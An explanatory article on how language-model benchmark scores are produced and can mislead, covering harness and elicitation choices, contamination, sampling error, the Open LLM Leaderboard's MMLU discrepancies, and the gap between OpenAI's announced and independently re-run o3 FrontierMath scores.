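# Independent evaluation of language models: Chatbot Arena, HELM, model cards and company-reported scores

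## What a language model's score is and who reports it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models every few months and publish test scores for each one, comparing it with older models and competitors' models. A company-reported score is one that the model's maker measured and published itself, while an independent evaluation is a test that someone else ran and published. Many scores fall between the two, because testing a model involves several decisions, and the company may make some of them and leave the rest to outsiders.

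### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions at about PhD level, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

A harness is the software that gives a model the test questions and scores its answers. Harnesses vary widely in how much they help the model. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its earlier Claude models had struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness gave them extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots.

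The choice of harness can affect a score more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize defends both figures because the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the second measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it.

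Elicitation is the wider term for the prompts, tools, retries and computing time that a tester uses to get the best answers out of a model. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. (With reasoning effort set to "none" it scored 35.2%, so more effort does not always help.)

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, so the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, warns that contamination can falsely inflate scores. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built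 a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The drop doesn't prove contamination, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but the original score alone would have given a very different picture of Astra.

### Sampling error

Even a clean test with a fair harness gives a noisy number. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, which is 70%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score, because a few more or a few less of them would have happened to suit the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is then

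√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% interval: plus or minus 6.4 points, so anywhere from about 64% to 76%. Halving that interval takes four times as many questions.

A comparison between two models is even noisier, since both scores carry error. Two models near 70% on 200 questions must differ by about 9 points for the gap to be statistically significant by the same standard. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question. Models tend to miss the same questions, so this method removes the noise that comes from shared difficulty. If their results correlate at 0.5, the required gap falls from 9 points to 6.4. The method requires each model's result on each question, which a table of percentages doesn't include.

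The simple formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for this grouping, compared with 0.44 without it. Scores also vary because a model usually picks its words partly by chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for these calculations, notes that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

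### Where scores appear

A reader comes across scores in four kinds of source.

A company announcement is the web page where a maker presents a new model, usually with a table comparing its scores with those of rivals. The maker chooses the table's rows and writes the accompanying text.

A standardised suite, such as the academic project HELM, puts many models through the same tests under one procedure. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that sells no frontier model of its own, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that this Anthropic model scored 65 on the firm's index, where the median for comparable models is 40.

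In a vote-based ranking, people see two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each model. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models from four companies scored within 25 points of one another on Arena, with the leader at 1,503.

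The company that makes a model describes what it is for and how it was tested in a short model card or a longer system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly about safety, with chapters on resistance to manipulation, false statements, and whether people can follow the model's reasoning.

### One announcement's table and its footnotes

The table in the GPT-6 Astra announcement has 40 rows and six columns, one for each of two OpenAI models, three Anthropic models and one Google model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a successor in November 2026, but the older table is a good example of company-reported scores. Six of the 40 rows are shown below as columns, with one row per model and a dash where OpenAI gives no figure.

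| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | HealthBench Professional | Internal Data Science Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 96.0% | 57.2% | 53.3% | 63.4% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 94.6% | – | 47.5% | 60.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 93.7% | 65.0% | 50.9% | 58.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 92.6% | 63.8% | 53.5% | 60.9% | 34.7% |
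| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 93.7% | 63.6% | 53.4% | 56.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 95.3% | – | 43.6% | 52.1% | – |

To its credit, OpenAI includes rows in its table where Astra loses, some by a wide margin. Astra trails all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI is less careful in the text, where it calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra leads in only three of the six coding rows, and one of those three is an internal OpenAI test.

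Many of the gaps are also too small to mean much. On GPQA Diamond, the best of the six models scored 3.4 points higher than the worst. With 198 questions and one run per model, the 95% interval on that difference is about plus or minus 4.6 points, so readers can't reliably rank even those two without question-by-question results.

OpenAI gives no rival's score in 13 of the 40 rows, and the Google column has only eight figures. Eight rows have "internal" in their names, which means that OpenAI wrote the test and an outsider cannot repeat it.

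Below the table, OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". In ARC Prize's results, for example, Astra with the harness that preserves reasoning scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% one or two settings lower, and the table lists the 99.9%. The difference is trivial in this case, but always taking the best of several noisy results pushes scores up. OpenAI adds that it ran its models in a research environment or through its developer interface, and that the public version of ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

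The numbered footnotes matter more. In the one on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, OpenAI says it used its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (30.2%) have no such note. If those two models ran on the standard harness, the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. Astra would still have a large lead, but a much smaller one than the table shows.

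FrontierCode checks whether code meets the standards of a well-kept project. For this test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless test files, follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it did not optimise this prompt for the test and that the text resembles what its coding product already uses, but the prompt still describes roughly what the test rewards. On BenchCAD, a row not shown above, the Claude scores come from a version of the test with three modifications, so the models in that row did not all take the same test. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4, one of its own models, to grade the answers.

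Anthropic's tables need the same kind of reading. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) examines the release table of 14 tests. Seven rows had a dash instead of a score for a rival from OpenAI or Google. In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the Fable column showed scores for Mythos, which ordinary users cannot get. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 and compared it with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it pointed out that Fable's result left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

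### Five choices

For any published score, someone chose the test, holds the questions, ran the model, paid for the evaluation and decided to publish the result. The more of these things the model's maker did, the less independent the evaluation is.

Whoever picks the test decides which strengths can show up, and the internal rows in OpenAI's table are the clearest example. Whoever holds the questions can train a model on them or use them for practice, so ARC Prize keeps part of its benchmark unpublished. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. According to an Epoch AI disclosure relayed by the software company Vellum, OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. This doesn't prove misuse, but an outsider can't easily rule it out.

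*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked some test prompts and passed others to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These handovers also affect Anthropic's own scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, R&D World (2026) lists 88.0 for the restricted Mythos 5 and 84.3 for the public Fable 5, and attributes the difference to the handovers. Which score better represents the model depends on whether the reader wants to know what the model can do or what a customer will get.

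The cost of testing limits who can check a model's score. ARC Prize's best run of Astra on the standard harness cost about $26,000, and Artificial Analysis puts the cost of running Fable 5.2 at $26.54 per task in its index. An evaluator that takes money from a model's maker to cover these costs has a reason to stay on good terms with the maker, and one that refuses the money may still depend on the maker for access before release.

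The last decision, about publication, is easy to overlook. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR states this above its findings, so a reader can allow for it. Other outside results are published with less explanation. In the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic said that customers with early access had run their own tests, and it printed "a selection" of what they reported.

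### Misleading with true numbers

A maker that controls all five choices can make its new model look better than an equally good rival. If it runs both models on 20 benchmarks, chance alone will put the new one ahead on about ten. If the maker publishes only those ten results, its model leads on every benchmark in the table. Every number is correct, and anyone who repeats one of the ten tests on the same questions may well get a similar result. The maker can widen the gaps by trying its own model at several effort settings and the rival's at only one, or by tailoring the harness to its own model. It can also print a dash in place of the rival's score wherever the rival still leads.

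This trick depends mostly on the maker choosing which results to publish. If someone else had been required to publish all 20, the sweep would have disappeared, even though the maker had picked every test. Checking the published results is still useful, and Stanford HAI notes that outside testers have documented models scoring lower than their developers reported. But these checks can't reveal the results that the maker left out.

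A score can also become a less accurate measure without anyone hiding anything. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, an honest team might check a benchmark every week and keep whatever training changes raise the score. Some of those changes make the model better at science or programming, while others only fit it to quirks of the test, such as how the questions are phrased. The two kinds can't be told apart from the score alone.

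This pressure remains when an outsider runs the test, because developers benefit from a higher place in any ranking that buyers trust. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to Arena.

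## Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and the different MMLU scores of one model

Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, a website where anyone can download AI models and datasets. In 2023 one of its research teams wanted to compare several published models and found it nearly impossible to reproduce the scores their makers had published. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, makers published scores without code that others could run, and mostly chose prompts and settings that gave their models the best chance of a high score.

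The team decided to run every model itself, with the same questions in the same order. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, by an early participant, describes the result as initially an internal tool. It became the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Hugging Face ran the tests using spare time on its own computing cluster, with a harness (testing software) from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

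### One model, two scores

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In June 2023, users noticed that the MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA-65B was far lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The gap seemed to mean that either Meta had overstated its result or Hugging Face had made a mistake.

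Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that Meta had adapted the code written by MMLU's developers, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness. HELM, Stanford's test suite, had a third version of the MMLU evaluation. Hugging Face ran all three on eight models, five of which are shown here with scores in per cent.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
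|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B beats both larger LLaMA models on EleutherAI's harness and loses to both on the other two programs. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, does little better than guessing on those two but scores about seven points higher on the harness. Sampling error can't explain these differences. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the harness, report margins of error of less than one point on MMLU scores in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024).

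### Three ways to read an answer

One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The right answer is A, that it damaged support for the American economic model. The wrong answers are that it caused anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis (B), increased support for American leadership under President Obama (C), or reduced global use of the dollar (D).

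All three programs give the model five solved examples, then the question, the options and the word "Answer:". The original code and HELM begin with a line naming the subject, but the harness does not. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and only the harness puts "Choices:" before the options.

The programs differ more in how they read the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities below, for what a model writes after "Answer:", are invented for illustration. The third column is the chance that the model, after writing the letter, would go on to write out the option in full.

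| Option | Letter | Full text after the letter | Whole answer | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | −0.201 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | −0.270 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | −0.216 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 | −0.391 |

The four letters add up to 0.60. Of the remaining 0.40, suppose that 0.35 belongs to the word "The".

The original code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. A has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point, even though it would have written "The" if it could have produced any token.

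HELM scores the text the model would generate. The most probable token is "The", which isn't a valid answer, so the model gets no credit.

The January 2023 version of the harness, which produced the board's first scores, compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. Here C has the highest probability, 0.075, so the model gets no point. This method tends to favour short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A tester can correct for that by dividing the logarithm of each whole answer's probability by the number of tokens in the answer. If each word, letter and full stop counts as one token, MMLU's wording of A has 14 tokens and its wording of C has 12. After this correction A has the highest score, and the model gets the point again.

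LLaMA-65B scored almost the same on the original code and HELM, so it probably answered with a letter nearly every time. Whole-answer scoring is therefore the most likely cause of most of the gap. But Hugging Face didn't test the prompt wording and the scoring method separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed. The harness may also have had a bug. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the leaderboard's version of the harness split text into tokens incorrectly, and that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average.

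Some models are better tested on answer letters and others on whole answers. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with a fill-in-the-blank format and 26.5% when it had to pick a letter. The model could answer the questions but couldn't follow the lettered format. They write that if the lettered format had been standard when they built the model, they might have concluded that its training data was worthless. Mixtral-8x7B, a newer model, did better with letters on the harder ARC questions, scoring 81.3% compared with 56.7% in the fill-in format.

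Models trained for conversation also complicate scoring because they may begin with a phrase instead of a letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the most probable first letter with the answer the model then writes. On MMLU, Gemma-7B-Instruct scored 30.2% by the first method and 50.8% by the second, while one Mistral model's score barely changed (53.2% and 53.6%). *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) covers five methods, including one in which researchers classified the written answers by hand.

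Meta's MMLU score for LLaMA was reproducible with the method Meta had used. EleutherAI's contributors settled the dispute over it by changing the harness to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard.

As a general rule, if the people who train models agree on a procedure, Biderman and colleagues adopt it in the harness, even over the benchmark's official code. They argue that trainers are hard to persuade and often don't give outsiders access to the model they tested, so copying their procedure is the only way to get comparable numbers. That's a sensible reason, but the rule gives trainers considerable influence over how outsiders test their models.

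Developers also kept using their own methods. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts, and gives Google's post on Gemini Ultra as an example. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on models from the company Liquid AI, describes an internal harness that takes the model's most probable token as the answer if it is a valid letter, and otherwise takes the most probable of the four letters. Only because the company described its method can readers work out that, apart from the treatment of spaces, it gives the same result as comparing the four letters' probabilities from the start.

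### Open submission

Anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard. Hugging Face evaluated more than 7,500 models in the first year, and about 2 million people visited the leaderboard in ten months. A high ranking could bring a small developer attention, job offers or investors.

xxyyy123, in *Brainstorming*, a thread on the board's forum, complained that merged models had taken over the top ranks. Merging means combining the weights of existing models, which is far cheaper than training a new one. Another user listed how far the best descendant of Mistral-7B on each test had improved on the original. The gain was 35.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 30.6 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On MMLU it was 1.1.

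Such lopsided gains suggest, but don't prove, that developers were training for particular tests. Practice on mathematics problems can also make a model better at mathematics. Users in the thread disagreed about when such practice counts as cheating. A member of the leaderboard team conceded that the leaderboard had a contamination problem. The team was working on tools to detect it, since it seldom knew what data a model had been trained on.

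Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, found a way to measure the problem without seeing the training data. They compare a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a similar reference test, and use about 20 other models to correct for the difference in difficulty. The inflation is

δ = S(benchmark) − H(S(reference))

where S is the model's score and H converts a reference score into the benchmark score expected of a model at that level. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test. Other models at that level would get 37% on the benchmark, but this one gets 72%, so its score is inflated by 35 points.

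The researchers applied the method to the three highest-ranked models on the board with about 7 billion weights each, as of May 2024. Compared with different tests of the same skills, all three had scores inflated by more than 10 points on GSM8K, on HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and on ARC. These figures need some caution because two tests of one skill can differ in format. Microsoft's Phi-2 had a 39-point excess on GSM8K, which the researchers attributed mostly to a reference test that gave it no room to write out its reasoning. Newly written questions in the style of GSM8K provide stronger evidence. Compared with those, the three models' GSM8K scores were still inflated by about 7 points.

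Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection may have caused much of this, without anyone training on the test questions. If 1,000 models each had a 70% chance of getting any question right on a 1,000-question test, and their errors were unrelated, the luckiest would typically score almost 75%. Related models make many of the same errors, so the real effect is smaller. But developers who merged models often chose the settings that scored best on the benchmarks, then merged the resulting models again.

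Biderman and colleagues report that some developers fine-tuned models (gave them further training) to fit the leaderboard's answer format, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of the evaluation harness. Publishing the harness code had made the scores reproducible, but it also let developers see exactly which format to train for.

Several users in the forum thread asked for secret tests. Others objected that this would only shift the need for trust from model makers to the people running the tests, and that customers couldn't tell whether a secret test resembled their own work.

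### The second version and the closure

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on the leaderboard. It said that models had reached baseline human performance on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, and that GSM8K and TruthfulQA had appeared in training data. The tests had also had faults. On GSM8K the harness cut off answers at the first colon, which lowered the scores of wordy models by many points, some to zero.

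The six new benchmarks included MMLU-Pro, with ten options per question instead of four, and GPQA, whose developers restrict access to the questions to reduce contamination. The others covered competition mathematics, long puzzles, following exact instructions and a mixture of reasoning tasks. The new board also adjusted each score for guessing:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score)/(100 − chance score)

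One model might score 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, while a second model scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25, so the first model is ahead. But random guessing scores about 50 on the two-option test. If that test is rescaled so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays 100, the first model's 52 becomes 4, and the second model's 40 counts as 0 because it is below the guessing level. The averages are then 2 and 5, which puts the second model ahead.

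Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new ranking with a score of 43.02. Some models moved as many as 59 places, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Hugging Face also let logged-in users vote on which models to test first, partly because some people had been submitting many variants at once.

Harder questions didn't prevent scoring errors. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because the scoring software had rejected correct mathematical answers over their formatting. The average score on the math benchmark rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

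The board closed a month later. It had tested over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced that it was retired and recommended several others, starting with Chatbot Arena. burtenshaw's only stated reason was that sharing the work among many leaderboards was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. One user replied that the recommended boards mostly covered the big providers' models, so independent developers no longer had a way to compare their own work with the official figures.

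### Scores from makers and users

In February 2026, Hugging Face returned to the problem with a feature that relies on other people to run the tests. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), the owner of a benchmark can publish its instructions on the Hub, and the site then collects every score reported for it into a leaderboard. Developers can post scores for their own models, and any user can propose a score for any model. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the feature launched as a beta and that the site keeps a history of who added or changed each result.

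Labels show where a score came from, but a "community" score may still rest entirely on tests run by the model's maker. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, "verified" means that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a specified harness, while "community" means only that someone has proposed the score and the maker hasn't yet accepted it. For instance, *Add community evaluation results for SWE-BENCH_VERIFIED*, an automated submission from the Hugging Face employee nielsr, lists as "community-provided" a result copied from the model's own card.

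Makers can also remove an outsider's score from their model's page by closing the proposal, and a benchmark's owner can hide a model from its leaderboard. Both powers help guard against wrong scores, which anyone can submit, but a maker can also remove a correct score it dislikes.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, presents a shared format for recording who ran a test, whether they made the model, and which settings they used. By May 2026 its collection of results covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It keeps both MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B, 63.7 and 48.8, as valid results from different harnesses. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores from the collection to the Hub and flags any that conflict with a score already there.

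Records like these would have solved the LLaMA puzzle quickly, because documented differences in software caused the gap between the two scores. They would have helped much less with the inflated scores at the top of the old board, which anyone could reproduce by running the same public questions through the same harness. Hugging Face acknowledges that its new system won't stop developers from training on test sets.

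## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath: the company's figure and the outside re-run

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, consists of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. Epoch has published only a few of them and keeps the rest secret to keep developers from training on them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The answer is usually a number or formula that a computer can check, with no list of options to guess from.

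In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported that it had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for most rivals. When OpenAI released o3 four months later, Epoch ran the test itself and got about 10%. By then the public had learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of its questions and answers.

### The drop from 25% to 10%

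OpenAI did attach a condition to its figure. Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, as saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Epoch published its own result two days later, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). The cheaper o4-mini, released at the same time, scored higher than o3, at 15% to 19%.

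Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, allowed more computing time or tested on different problems. The November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and the one Epoch used in April had 290. Crouse adds that OpenAI's December result came from a prerelease version of the model.

The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The standard error is about 3.2 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for 10% on 290, so the 95% margin on the difference is about 7 points.

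The new problems alone probably can't explain the gap either. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set kept all 180, a model that solved those 45 and failed all 110 new ones would still have scored 15.5%.

That leaves the model, the computing time and the harness. All three may have changed at once, and two percentages can't separate them.

### The same two models on ARC-AGI-1

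ARC Prize had better evidence because it tested both versions of o3 on the same 100 unpublished tasks from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. The December results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the April results come from its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
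|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | High effort | No valid score |

At medium effort, the released model scored about 23 points below the cheaper of the two preview runs. Different questions can't explain this gap. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers couldn't get as much computing time as the preview had used. The preview had also trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, while OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released model directly on them.

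So at least on ARC-AGI-1, the December scores came from a system that customers couldn't use. (Meta faced a similar complaint in 2025 over Llama 4's score on Arena.) It is still unclear how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the computing time.

ARC Prize's high-effort run of the released o3 shows how an outside tester can also go wrong. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. Ignoring the missing answers would give a score of 82%, which would be too high because o3 tended to return answers to the easier tasks first. Counting them as wrong would give about 30%, which would mostly measure timeouts. ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard.

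### Who owned the questions

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owns them and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned hold-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

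Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then made the partnership public but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the questions or could see them. This became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't been told about OpenAI's involvement.

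Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI acknowledged in its written statement that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and that many of them hadn't known.

Besiroglu's defence relied on the hold-out set, which he described as unseen by OpenAI and as a way to verify its models independently. But Epoch said in its statement that it was still completing the set's 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. Withholding only the solutions is weaker protection than Besiroglu's description suggests, since a company can pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, was more careful. The Decoder quotes him as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its score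 accurately, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run the model on the hold-out set.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A developer could keep that promise and still benefit from having the problems, for instance by testing several versions of a model on FrontierMath and announcing the best.

The April re-run can't show whether OpenAI did anything of the kind, because if o3 had memorised solutions, it would have done well in Epoch's run too. A better check is to compare a model's score on the hold-out problems with its score on the rest, as long as the two groups are equally hard. Even that would detect only a large inflation of the score, because for a model scoring 25%, the 95% margin on 50 problems is about 12 points either way.

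### How a company's choices move its score

Computing time often goes into extra attempts. A tester can let a model answer the same question many times and submit the most common answer, which is called majority voting. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its other attempts evenly over six wrong answers. A single attempt earns 0.4 points on average. With several hundred attempts the right answer is almost certain to be the most common, and the model gets the full point. (Voting hurts the model on questions where one particular wrong answer is more common than the right one.)

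The o3 preview's results on ARC-AGI-1 give an idea of how much extra attempts can raise a score. Going from 6 samples per task to 1,024 added about 12 points, while ARC Prize's estimate of the cost per task rose from $26 to $4,560.

Counting a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds is even more generous, because someone who knows the right answer has to pick out the correct attempt. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. OpenAI labelled both figures and put the single-attempt one in its table.

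A company can also leave questions out. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and in each one a model must fix a real fault in a software project. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of them for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties with the rest. The effect is usually small, but it can change the order of two close competitors. If a model scores 70% on 477 problems, its score on all 500 must lie between 66.8% and 71.4%.

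Tools affect scores more on some tests than on others. In its GPT-6 Astra table, OpenAI gives scores for Humanity's Last Exam with tools and for ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, without them. Neither score is comparable to a rival's score from the opposite condition. Epoch AI points out that a model with web search may also find the test questions online. To prevent this, evaluators have to continually update a list of blocked websites.

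The harness matters most on tests where a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Epoch prefers a standard harness for comparing models, because someone who builds a harness for one model can keep adjusting it until the score goes up.

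### When the outside score is too low

Companies can fairly complain that a standard harness may leave out features a model needs. OpenAI made this argument in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

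OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, so the higher score is the better guide for customers. But OpenAI looked for faults because the low score puzzled it, and a company that investigates only disappointing results will miss errors that raise its models' scores.

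ARC Prize now labels and lists results from both kinds of harness on its leaderboard, but people who repeat the results sometimes leave the labels out. Many outlets repeated the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from OpenAI's table. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* confirms that the two figures came from different harnesses and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage didn't warn readers.

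Outside evaluators can also get low scores because of faults in the services they use to reach a model. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Hosts made more errors with a newer model than with an established one, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish soon after a release. The choice of software interface can matter as much. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-percentage-point difference between two interfaces on tau-bench, in which a model deals with simulated users.

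Epoch's own testing is open to this objection. Epoch says in its description of its testing methods that it accesses OpenAI's models through an interface called Chat Completions, but OpenAI advises testers to use a newer one that retains reasoning. Epoch's scores for those models may therefore be somewhat low.

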